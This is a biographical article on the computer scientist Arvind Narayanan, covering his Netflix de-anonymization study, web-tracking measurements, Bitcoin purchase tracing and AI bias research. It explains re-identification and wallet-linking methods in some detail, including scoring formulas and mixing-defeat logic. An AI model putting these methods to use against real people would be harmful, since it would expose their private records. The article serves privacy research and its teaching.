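# Arvind Narayanan: a career from data privacy to the study of AI

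## Tracing anonymous data to people: Texas and Stanford, 2004 to 2012

Arvind Narayanan is an American computer scientist at Princeton University, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which combines computer science with public policy. He became known for his work on de-anonymization, which means linking records stripped of names back to the people they describe. He later measured how companies track people across websites, studied how Bitcoin payments can be traced, and criticized exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence.

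Narayanan finished his degrees at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2004 and earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009. His adviser, Vitaly Shmatikov, co-wrote his two best-known privacy studies. His thesis, *Data Privacy: the Non-interactive Setting*, dealt with data that an owner publishes once and then no longer controls. He did a short postdoc at Stanford, where he worked closely with the cryptographer Dan Boneh, and moved to Princeton in September 2012.

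### Why removing names seemed enough

Hospitals, companies and statistical offices hold personal records that outside researchers would like to study. They usually de-identified the records before sharing them, deleting names, addresses and similar details and treating the rest as safe. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that the remaining details could still identify people. A medical database released in Massachusetts gave each patient's gender, date of birth and ZIP code, and Sweeney used a list of registered voters to pick out the record of the governor, William Weld. Sweeney later proposed a remedy called k-anonymity. The publisher decides in advance which columns an outsider might know, then makes those columns less precise until each combination of their values appears in at least k records.

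That remedy works only if the publisher knows which columns are risky. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released a dataset in which any column might be risky. On October 2, 2006, it offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. Each rating was dated, and numbers replaced the subscribers' names. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably", because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

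Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested that assurance in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, whose conference version has the better-known title *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*. Their argument relied on auxiliary information, meaning what an outsider already knows about a person and can match against an anonymous dataset. For example, a colleague may remember three films that someone praised over lunch. Hundreds or thousands of others rated each film, so no single one identifies the person, but very few people rated all three at about the same time. The average subscriber had rated a little over 200 of nearly 18,000 films, and the data were sparse, meaning that most subscribers had no close match in the dataset. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, most had nobody else above 0.5, even when the comparison ignored ratings and dates and looked only at which films each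 person had rated.

### How the matching worked

The algorithm begins by comparing the auxiliary information with every record in the dataset and giving each record a score:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho'_i|/1.5} + e^{-|d_i-d'_i|/30}\right)$$

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For film *i*, ρ and d are the rating and date in the attacker's notes, and ρ′ and d′ are those in the candidate record. An exact match on rating or date contributes 1, and the contribution shrinks as the two values drift apart. A film missing from the record contributes nothing. (The paper prints the exponents without minus signs or absolute values, but only the form above rewards close matches, as its text intends.)

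The fraction in front is the weight, where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Films with fewer ratings get more weight because few people could match on them by chance.

The algorithm then checks whether the highest-scoring record stands out. It subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the result the eccentricity. If it is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match.

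In an invented example, an attacker knows two films that a colleague rated, an obscure one with 100 raters and a blockbuster with 100,000. With natural logarithms, the obscure film has a weight of 0.217 and the blockbuster 0.087.

| Record | Obscure film | Blockbuster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same rating, 3 days off: 1.905 | One star and 15 days off: 1.120 | 0.511 |
| B | Not rated: 0 | Same rating, same day: 2 | 0.174 |

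Record B matches the blockbuster perfectly but still scores lower than A. If the standard deviation of all scores is 0.05 (also invented), A leads by 6.7 standard deviations and the algorithm accepts it. If we added a record C, identical to A except that its date for the obscure film is six days off instead of three, C would score 0.492. A's lead would fall to about 0.4 standard deviations, and the algorithm would not select a match.

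Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved, for a simpler version of the method, why so few facts are enough. Suppose a wrong record agrees with any one randomly chosen fact with probability below 1 − δ. It then survives m facts with probability at most (1 − δ)^m, and the chance that any of N records wrongly survives is at most N(1 − δ)^m. That chance drops to ε or less once

$$m \geq \frac{\log N - \log \varepsilon}{-\log(1-\delta)}$$

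The number of facts an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. With δ at one half, doubling the number of people in the dataset requires the attacker to know just one more fact, so a larger dataset gives people little extra protection. In *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*, Datta, Sharma and Sinha later proved theorems about a variant of the algorithm to explain why the original had worked on the Netflix data.

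### What the tests found

To measure success rates, Narayanan and Shmatikov simulated attackers. They took a few ratings from a random record, added errors, and had the algorithm search for the original record. With eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, the algorithm could single out 99 percent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 percent.

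The other 32 percent were not safe either. An attacker who starts with nothing needs about 19 bits of information to pick one record out of half a million, each bit being a yes-or-no answer that halves the field. After two ratings and dates, about 3 bits remained, which leaves some eight candidates. (Narayanan called his blog *33 Bits of Entropy*, after the number of bits that single out one person among everyone alive.)

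An attacker who didn't know the dates of the ratings needed more than two films, but could still identify 84 percent of subscribers from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if two of the eight were wrong. Ninety percent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

Netflix had released only a sample of its records and had altered some of the data, but neither safeguard did much to prevent identification. Sampling meant that a match might belong to a stranger who resembled a target whose record was not released. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again. With high probability, the algorithm reported no match rather than a false one. To check how much the data had been altered, they obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances and found their records in the dataset. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed in one record and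 at most 5 of 229 in the other.

These percentages show how much an attacker needs to know, but not how often a real attacker would know it, because the auxiliary information came from the dataset itself and the errors were simulated. A second, much smaller test used public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their own names. IMDb's terms restricted automated collection, so Narayanan and Shmatikov tried only a few dozen users. Two of them matched Netflix records, with eccentricities of 28 and 15, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the others.

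Nobody confirmed the two matches independently, though leads of that size are very hard to attribute to chance. One of the records exposed a person's ratings of political documentaries, religious films and films with gay themes, none of which that person had rated publicly. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the IMDb test a proof of concept and warned that it did not show what share of IMDb users the method could find. Schneier on Security's *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset* (2007) similarly noted that the researchers had reversed the anonymity only of sampled subscribers who also rated films on IMDb under their own names, not of the whole dataset. IMDb was only one possible source of auxiliary information, however, and the simulations apply just as well to an employer who has overheard a conversation about films.

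### Awards, a lawsuit and a canceled contest

The study won the 2008 Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies. In accepting the award, Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed to negotiations then under way between Google and Viacom over how much YouTube viewing data Google would hand over, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Congratulations to the PET Award Winners* (2008). In 2019 the paper also received the Test of Time Award of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

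Meanwhile, Netflix planned a second contest using customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, which were similar to the details that had identified Governor Weld. On December 17, 2009, four Netflix users filed a class action alleging that the first release had violated fair-trade laws and the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that protects rental records. The Federal Trade Commission also raised privacy concerns. Netflix canceled the second contest on March 12, 2010 and settled the suit that month, so no court decided whether the release had been unlawful.

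### Friendships and writing style

The pattern of links in a social network can be as distinctive as a person's film ratings. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could plant fake accounts in a network before its owner released an anonymous copy, then use them as landmarks. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) used Flickr as auxiliary information to identify users in a Twitter network with names removed, without large numbers of fake accounts.

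The attack had two stages, which *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks* (2017) calls seed identification and mapping propagation. The attacker first identifies a few people, the seeds, who appear in both networks. The algorithm then pairs other accounts whose links to the seeds are similar in the two networks, using each new pair to help find the next.

The Twitter data covered 224,000 accounts and the Flickr data 3.3 million, according to *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016). Among users whom Narayanan and Shmatikov could verify as members of both services, the algorithm correctly identified 30.8 percent and got 12.1 percent wrong, although less than 15 percent of those users' relationships overlapped. These figures provide little information about people who appear in just one of the two datasets.

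In 2011 Narayanan, Elaine Shi and Benjamin Rubinstein described how they had won a contest on predicting social-network links by de-anonymizing the contest's data. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and six colleagues trained software to match unsigned text to its author by habits such as word choice and punctuation. With a pool of 100,000 blog authors, the software's first guess was right more than 20 percent of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. The method can identify only someone who has other writing in the pool, and its first guess is usually wrong, but it can greatly shorten a list of suspects.

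### The dispute over de-identification

The legal scholar Paul Ohm drew on this research in 2009 to argue that anonymization had failed as a basis for privacy law. In June 2014, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the best-known rebuttal, *Setting the Record Straight*, by Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, and the foundation's Daniel Castro. They mainly blamed commentators, who they said had exaggerated sound research into a claim that de-identification never works. They warned that this claim would lead owners of useful data to refuse to share it or to stop trying to protect it.

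Cavoukian and Castro pointed out that Narayanan and Shmatikov had identified only two of the 480,189 people in the Netflix data, or 0.0004 percent. *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, compared this to the odds of a lightning strike. The calculation is mistaken because Narayanan and Shmatikov had run the IMDb test on a few dozen people and had not tried to find the rest. In *No silver bullet* (2014), Narayanan and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten likened this reasoning to calling a car alarm safe because a demonstration video showed only one car being hacked. They added that the critics had passed over the study's main result, which was that anyone who knows a few of a person's films has a high chance of identifying that person in the data.

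The critics argued more convincingly that most famous attacks had hit badly prepared data. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data at the University of Ottawa, had led a review of 14 published attacks, which he and Cavoukian cited in *De-identification Protocols* (2014). Only two of the 14 had targeted records that met an existing standard, and in one of those the attackers correctly identified 0.013 percent of the records. This is evidence that careful preparation lowers the risk, but published attacks are a poor sample of possible ones. Narayanan and Felten noted that most de-anonymization takes only programming and basic statistics, and that journals often reject such work as too simple.

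Both camps also analyzed the same dataset. For the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health, El Emam's team de-identified a set of insurance claims and estimated the risk of identification at 0.84 percent. The organizers hired Narayanan to attack the data before its release. Using different assumptions about what an attacker knows, he estimated the risk at up to 12.5 percent, because a quarter of the patients had seven or more diagnosis codes and about half of those patients would be unique to someone who knew seven of their codes.

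In *De-Identification* (2014), El Emam and Arbuckle called this unrealistic, since most patients could not list their own codes. They also stressed that the attack had not identified anyone. Narayanan and Felten found the original assumptions no less arbitrary, including the assumption that an attacker would not know whether a patient's heart attack came before or after a broken arm.

The argument continued in the comments under *No silver bullet*, the CITP blog post announcing the reply. Luk Arbuckle objected that the dataset was a random sample, so a patient who was unique in it might have matched other people outside it. Another commenter answered that a nosy neighbor could still look for a matching record and draw a probable conclusion.

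Narayanan reached his 12.5 percent figure by changing the assumptions, and it does not measure how many patients anyone would have identified in practice. He wrote that El Emam's team had done the best job possible and that no large public database existed to match the records against. But two experts had studied the same file and their estimates differed by a factor of fifteen, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Felten's broader claim that such probabilities depend mostly on guesses about the attacker.

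The two sides disagreed less about data like Netflix's than their papers' titles suggest. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that records with very many data points per person might also need restrictive legal agreements. Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting datasets are now of this kind. The average Netflix customer had 213 ratings, each with a date, which makes 426 data points.

They disagreed more deeply about how to respond to a successful attack. ITIF's *Protecting Data Innovation and Privacy* (2014) presented each new attack as a chance to improve anonymization methods, as in computer security. Narayanan and Felten answered that nobody can recall a published dataset, whereas a software company can send out a fix. Their example was New York City's release of 173 million taxi trip records, which disguised drivers and cabs with an easily reversed code. El Emam and Arbuckle agreed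 that the city had anonymized the data poorly, and saw this as a reason to spread better practice.

In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argued further that released data become more vulnerable every year, as techniques improve and new datasets appear. Daniel Barth-Jones, another de-identification specialist, thought critics of the practice were asking too much of it. In a column that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarized, he compared de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which people value without expecting perfect safety. The comparison suits a hospital sharing files with a few researchers under contract better than it suits a dataset that anyone can download and keep.

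In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a short retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) saw a modest role for de-identification in stopping honest employees from peeking at data. For public releases, they wanted data owners to prove that nobody could link the records to people, instead of leaving critics to prove that someone could. They favored differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to published results that no single person's record changes them much. But differential privacy can also offer little protection if epsilon, the setting that controls the noise, is too high, because the privacy risk grows exponentially with it. Scholars usually accept an epsilon of about 1. Outside researchers had found Apple using 16 per day, which Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated was more than a million times riskier.

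### Do Not Track

At Stanford, Narayanan also worked on web tracking, the recording of people's visits across many websites, usually by companies they never chose to deal with. People could already opt out, but only company by company, and often through cookies that were lost whenever they cleared their browser's cookies. In 2010 Narayanan and Jonathan Mayer, then a Stanford graduate student, argued for a single setting called Do Not Track.

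Whenever a browser requests a page, image or advertisement, it sends short lines of technical information called headers. With Do Not Track turned on, the browser added the header "DNT: 1", so every company that received the request would know the user did not want to be tracked. Narayanan and Mayer built working versions for browsers and servers. In March 2011 they and Sid Stamm of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, submitted a draft standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet.

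The signal told companies what the user preferred but did not block tracking. The major browsers adopted it, but most advertising companies ignored it, and no US law required them to comply. A working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web, spent years debating what a company that received the signal would have to do, and closed in 2019 without finishing a standard. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

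## Princeton from 2012: measuring web tracking and studying cryptocurrencies

Narayanan joined Princeton as an assistant professor and became part of CITP, which the university had founded in 2005 to study how digital technologies affect society. The center is a joint project of the engineering school and the school of public and international affairs, and Felten was its first director. Narayanan said he owed his career to the center (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). He became an associate professor on July 1, 2018, according to *Trustees approve 20 faculty promotions* (Princeton University, 2018), although some biographies give the year as 2014. He became a full professor in 2022.

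### How trackers recognize a visitor

Most web pages include material from companies other than the site's owner, such as advertisements, fonts and invisible code that counts visitors. When a browser fetches this material, it usually sends the company the address of the page the person is reading. A company whose material appears on many sites can therefore piece together someone's browsing history if it can tell which requests come from the same person.

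Companies usually do this with a cookie, a short piece of text that they store in the browser and that the browser sends back with each later request. A cookie that contains a unique number identifies the browser wherever the company's material appears. Browsers let each company read only its own cookies, so two trackers normally have different numbers for the same person. Cookie syncing lets them match these numbers. One tracker's code makes the browser send a request to the other tracker, with the first tracker's number in the address. The other tracker receives that number together with its own cookie, and the two companies can then merge their records on their own servers, where outsiders cannot see it.

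Browser fingerprinting identifies a device without storing anything on it, so clearing cookies does not change the fingerprint. A script collects details about the device, such as its fonts and screen size, which are rare in combination. In canvas fingerprinting, the script has the browser draw some text and then reads back the pixels, which vary slightly with the device's fonts, software and hardware.

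### A census of a million sites

Narayanan led the Princeton Web Transparency and Accountability Project, which investigated how companies collect and use personal information. Its measuring tool, OpenWPM, runs the Firefox browser automatically and records the cookies saved on disk, the traffic between browser and network, and the calls that scripts make to the browser's functions. Ordinary automation software could load about 800 pages at best before it froze or crashed, so OpenWPM restarts a failed browser and restores its cookies and history.

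In *Online Tracking*, Englehardt and Narayanan (2016) used the measurement tool OpenWPM to visit the homepages of the million most popular websites in January 2016. The crawl took 14 days, with 20 browsers running in parallel, and 917,261 sites loaded successfully. To find cookies that identified people, they ran two smaller crawls simultaneously on separate machines. They counted a cookie's value as an identifier if the cookie was set to last more than 90 days and the value had between 8 and 100 characters, stayed the same throughout each crawl and differed between the machines.

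More than 81,000 outside domains appeared on at least two sites, but only 123 of them appeared on more than 1 percent. Google owned the five most common and 12 of the top 20. A simple count of sites can mislead, however, because few people visit most of the million. Englehardt and Narayanan therefore proposed a measure they called prominence:

$$\text{Prominence}(t) = \sum_{s\ \text{containing}\ t} \frac{1}{\text{rank}(s)}$$

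The sum includes every site *s* where the outside domain *t* appears, and is based on the assumption that a site's traffic is inversely proportional to its rank. For example, a tracker found only on the sites ranked first and fourth scores 1.25, while one found on a thousand sites ranked around 900,000th scores about 0.001.

Blocking tools worked well against prominent trackers. Ghostery, a browser extension, cut the average number of outside domains per site from 17.7 to 3.3, and most of the prominent domains it let through supplied content such as maps. Ghostery was less effective against obscure trackers, probably because its developers compiled the blocklist by hand. With Firefox set to block cookies from outside companies, only 0.4 percent of sites still had them.

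Measuring cookie syncing required a browser that kept its cookies from site to site, so Englehardt and Narayanan ran a separate crawl of 100,000 sites. Of the 50 most common third-party domains, 45 shared an identifier with at least one other, though the researchers could not tell deliberate sharing from accidental leaks. One cookie was shared with 82 other parties, which together were present on 752 of the top 1,000 sites. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the US National Security Agency used advertising cookies to follow its targets, and a cookie shared this widely would make such tracking much easier.

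Canvas fingerprinting was rarer, appearing on 14,371 sites, or 1.6 percent, though on 5.1 percent of the top 1,000. Narayanan had co-written a study of the technique in 2014, and by 2016 the largest trackers had mostly stopped using it, which Englehardt and Narayanan attributed to the public backlash. But the number of domains using it had risen considerably, which suggests that publicity mainly influenced companies with a reputation to protect.

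They also discovered a fingerprinting method based on sound by watching known fingerprinting scripts for unusual behavior. A script generates an audio signal inside the browser, processes it and reads the result, which differs slightly between devices. On a demonstration page, 18,500 devices produced 713 different fingerprints. That is about 5.4 bits of information, and singling out one person takes 33, so a tracker would have to combine the audio fingerprint with other details.

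These figures describe the web of January 2016, and they understate how much tracking people encountered at the time, because the browser loaded only homepages and did not log in, scroll or click. When Englehardt and Narayanan added four inner pages for each of the top 10,000 sites, the average number of outside domains rose from 22 to 34, and the share of sites with canvas fingerprinting rose from 4 to 7 percent. A crawler also cannot detect what companies do with the data they collect.

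### Designs that push shoppers

Researchers later used OpenWPM to study dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they did not intend to make. Arunesh Mathur, then a Princeton graduate student, led the project, according to the University of Chicago. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used a crawler that imitated a customer by finding product pages, choosing a size or color, adding the item to the cart and going to the checkout, stopping before it paid. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.

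The crawler visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites and collected about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates and used software to group similar phrases into 10,277 clusters. One researcher narrowed these to 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then independently examined a sample of 200 clusters to check that they agreed on what counted as a dark pattern, and one of them went through the rest.

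They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of the total. Popular sites were more likely to have them. Some added unrequested products to the cart or made subscriptions hard to cancel, but messages that hurried the shopper were much more common. To check whether those messages were true, the researchers had the crawler return to the sites that showed them every four hours for five days, and they inspected the code behind many of the messages.

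| Message | Found | Shown to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Few items left in stock | 632 | 17 |
| Countdown to the end of an offer | 393 | 157 |
| What other shoppers are doing | 313 | 29 |

Mathur and colleagues classified a countdown timer as deceptive if it restarted after running out or if the offer was still available afterward. Of the 17 sites with false stock messages, 16 reduced the stated stock on a fixed schedule, regardless of what customers bought. The researchers also identified 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to shopping sites. Two of these companies openly advertised features that enabled deceptive messages.

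The 11 percent figure includes stock warnings and countdowns that may have been accurate. Across all types, the researchers confirmed deception in 234 cases on 183 sites. That number is probably too low, because they excluded stock figures that never changed and activity messages generated on a company's own servers, where they could not inspect the code. The crawler also searched only for text, so it missed many designs that rely on color or layout.

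Narayanan's work on tracking extended beyond the web as well. Rouse credits him with helping to uncover surveillance by smart TVs.

### Doubts about the "crypto dream"

Shortly after arriving at Princeton, Narayanan gave a talk at CITP called "What Happened to the Crypto Dream?" *The crypto dream* (2012), a reply on the blog Cryptography Engineering, called the talk fascinating. By "crypto" Narayanan meant cryptography in general, the mathematics of keeping information secret, not cryptocurrencies. In the 1980s and 1990s, the cypherpunk movement had expected cryptography to weaken governments by making payments and communication untraceable.

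Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, argued that this dream had failed because citizens of democracies mostly accept their governments and have little demand for tools to undermine them. He also pointed out that digital systems eventually have to interact with the physical world. For example, an anonymous market for goods is useless if the seller never ships them. He doubted that Bitcoin would revive the dream, writing that it was a fine technology with niche uses but "essentially no societal impact" so far.

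Many researchers had the more modest goal of building privacy into ordinary services. At Stanford, Narayanan had led a project that let friends' phones detect when they were near each other without revealing anyone's location to the company running the service. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, Narayanan (2013) asked why such tools had rarely reached the public. He rejected the usual explanations, that people do not want privacy and that the mathematics is too slow. He argued that users struggle to believe a location service can work without knowing their location, and that programmers who are not specialists cannot safely turn a research paper into working software. He added that many companies make money by reusing personal data and so have little reason to adopt tools that would stop them. He thought only regulation was strong enough to change that incentive.

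Narayanan nevertheless went on to study Bitcoin closely. With Joseph Bonneau, Felten, Andrew Miller and Steven Goldfeder, he wrote the textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* (2016), which has a companion online course. Princeton University's *Bio — Arvind Narayanan* calls the book widely used. His cryptocurrency research dealt largely with privacy. It included Mixcoin, a 2014 proposal to make services that hide the origin of bitcoins accountable to their users, and a 2017 analysis of weaknesses in Monero, a currency designed to be untraceable.

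### Linking an online purchase to a Bitcoin wallet

*When the cookie meets the blockchain* (Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues, 2017) combined Narayanan's work on tracking and on Bitcoin by examining whether web trackers could identify people who paid with bitcoins. Bitcoin records every payment in a permanent public ledger, the blockchain, which shows amounts and addresses. Addresses work like account numbers without names. A person's wallet, the software that holds the coins, can create any number of addresses, but analysts can often work out which ones belong together, for instance because one payment draws on several of them.

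Some users hide these connections with CoinJoin. Several people put coins of equal value into a joint transaction, and each receives a coin of that value at a new address. Because the transaction shuffles the order, the public ledger does not show whose coin went where.

Goldfeder and colleagues started with 1,438 sites from public lists of merchants that accepted Bitcoin. Only 283 were among the million most popular websites, and about half of those had stopped accepting it, which gives some support to Narayanan's early doubts about Bitcoin as everyday money. The researchers used a modified version of OpenWPM to go through the shopping process at the remaining 130.

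At least 53 shops sent details of purchases to outside companies. The details included the price in ordinary currency in 43 cases, and the exact bitcoin amount or the payment address in 17. Since shops normally use a new address for each sale, a tracker that has the address can find the payment immediately. Some leaks were accidental. The retailer Overstock's receipt page exposed the payment address to 42 outside domains because the page's URL contained it. But 295 of the 312 requests that carried purchase information were deliberate, mostly for advertising and measuring sales. The study also found that 49 shops passed on personal details such as names or email addresses.

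A tracker that knows only the price and approximate time of a purchase can still search for the payment in Bitcoin's public transaction record. It adds each possible shipping charge to the price and converts the totals into bitcoin to get the amounts to look for. In an invented example, a $24.99 order comes to 0.04165 bitcoin at a rate of $600 per bitcoin, but about 0.04163 at $600.30. The researchers used data from an exchange that recorded about 4.2 trades a minute, so a five-minute window contains about 21 rates. With five possible shipping charges, the tracker has roughly 100 amounts to search for.

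Goldfeder and colleagues simulated 10,000 purchases, using real prices and random times over two years. They assumed five possible totals, a five-minute uncertainty in the exchange rate and a 15-minute window for the payment. The method picked the right transaction 76 percent of the time. When the shopper had abandoned the purchase, it correctly reported no payment 62 percent of the time and otherwise chose a stranger's payment. As with the Netflix ratings, a few approximate facts were often enough to find one record in a huge public dataset.

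Without mixing, finding one of a buyer's payments would usually expose the rest of the wallet. CoinJoin prevents this for a single purchase, because the coin could have come from any of the wallets in the joint transaction. But a tracker that sees two purchases by the same person can compare the possible wallets for each. If one coin came from wallet A, B or C, and the other from C, D or E, only C could be the source of both.

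In general, if *W* is the set of wallets that could have supplied coin *c*, the tracker computes

$$\bigcap_{c} W_c$$

over all the coins it has linked to one person, and succeeds if a single wallet remains. More rounds of mixing make each set larger. CoinJoin transactions combined about four coins on average, so three rounds leave up to 64 possible sources. Even so, in simulations based on 78,697 real CoinJoin transactions, two purchases were enough to find the wallet 98 percent of the time after three rounds. The method worked best when the person had mixed the coins at very different times, because the two sets then had fewer wallets in common by chance.

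The researchers also tested the whole process with their own money. They made 21 purchases at 20 shops known to leak information, 11 of them with coins they had mixed once or twice. In 25 pairs of these mixed-coin purchases, the same tracker received information about both. Using only what such a tracker could know, the researchers identified their own wallet in 20 of the 25.

This shows that the method works on real purchases, but 20 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate of how often it would succeed. The pairs came from 11 purchases, so they overlapped, and the researchers had chosen shops that leaked data. They had also mixed all their coins within three days, which made the wallet harder to find than if they had mixed them over several months. They did not show that any tracker had used the method, but the companies could apply it later to records they already held.

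Blocking software reduced the number of shops that leaked purchase details from 53 to 25. Shops could stop the accidental leaks by generating payment codes themselves and keeping Bitcoin addresses out of their URLs. But to stop sharing prices, they would have to give up some advertising and sales analysis, the conflict of incentives that Narayanan had described in 2013. The same techniques could help police trace ransom payments or stolen coins.

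### Awards

Narayanan has won three Privacy Papers for Policymakers awards, according to Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan*. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gives these awards to bring research to lawmakers' attention, and its *Award-Winning Paper* lists the dark patterns study among the papers honored in February 2020. The White House named Narayanan a recipient of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE) in July 2019.

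## The turn to AI, 2016 to 2024: bias, failed predictions and AI Snake Oil

Narayanan's research on AI began with how computers represent language. Many programs represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, which an algorithm computes from a huge collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested whether embeddings contain human prejudices. The journal *Science* published the study in April 2017.

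### Testing words for bias

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure unspoken associations by timing how quickly people pair concepts. Someone who pairs pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects presumably associates flowers with pleasantness. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with the similarity between embeddings and called their version the Word Embedding Association Test.

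Each embedding in the study had 300 numbers, which define a direction in a space of 300 dimensions. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The test first measures whether a word *w* is closer to one set of words, *A* (such as pleasant words), than to another, *B* (such as unpleasant words):

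$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is the difference between their average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

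Here is an invented example with two flowers and two insects:

| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Tulip | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Moth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.17, so the effect size is about 1.8. The effect size can't exceed 2 when the two sets are equal in size.

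To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers considered every way of dividing the target words into two equal sets and calculated how often the difference would be at least as large. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-six probability. The real tests used more words, such as eight male and eight female names, which can be divided in 12,870 ways.

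Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had built from about 840 billion words of web text. They reproduced every psychological result they tested. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European-American names were closer to them than African-American names. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The matching test on people had given 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable, because one describes differences among words and the other differences among people.

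The embeddings also reflected employment patterns. For 50 occupations, the association between the job's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that job who were women. The researchers repeated all their tests on embeddings built from Google News articles with a different algorithm and again found strong effects, so the associations are unlikely to have come from one algorithm or one collection of text. But the word lists were short, and *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticized research of this kind for using small lists and often omitting neutral words as a comparison.

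The test measures associations in text, not how software treats people. Caliskan and colleagues also found the same stereotypes in a real product, Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations, the embeddings almost perfectly predicted which English pronoun the translation would use. These findings did not show how often such translations harmed anyone. To measure harm, researchers would have to study what happens when people use a particular system, such as one that ranks job applicants.

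Other researchers had proposed editing embeddings to remove bias. Caliskan and colleagues were skeptical, because an association that is harmful in one setting can be useful in another. Gender stereotypes about jobs should not influence hiring, but a historian would look for them in old job advertisements. Caliskan and colleagues preferred to leave the embeddings alone and control how a system acted on them.

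Narayanan summarized this view as "bias is meaning" in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the CITP blog. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that "doctor" may be correlated with men, but that being male is not part of what the word means. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that it might be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning". The practical argument does not depend on this definition, because someone who accepts Daumé's objection can still think it better to correct a hiring system's decisions than its word associations.

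Narayanan also wrote a textbook on discrimination by automated systems, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt.

### The "snake oil" talk

In November 2019 Narayanan gave a talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, about whether AI products worked at all. He used "AI snake oil" to mean AI products that do not, and often cannot, work as advertised. He posted the slides on November 19, and people downloaded them tens of thousands of times. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, according to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*.

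Narayanan argued that companies were exploiting confusion about the term "AI", which covers technologies with little in common. A program that mastered the board game Go was a real achievement, but it had nothing to do with software that companies said could predict job performance. He therefore sorted AI by the task it was supposed to do.

He thought AI was making rapid progress at perception, such as recognizing faces or transcribing speech. These tasks have correct answers, such as whether two photographs show the same person, so software can learn them from enough examples. He expected slower progress on tasks that require judgment, such as detecting hate speech or grading essays, and thought AI would never be perfect at them because reasonable people disagree about the answers.

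Narayanan called it "fundamentally dubious" to predict social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime, succeed in a job or become a terrorist. He and Kapoor later used the term "predictive AI" for software that forecasts what will happen to a person in order to guide a decision.

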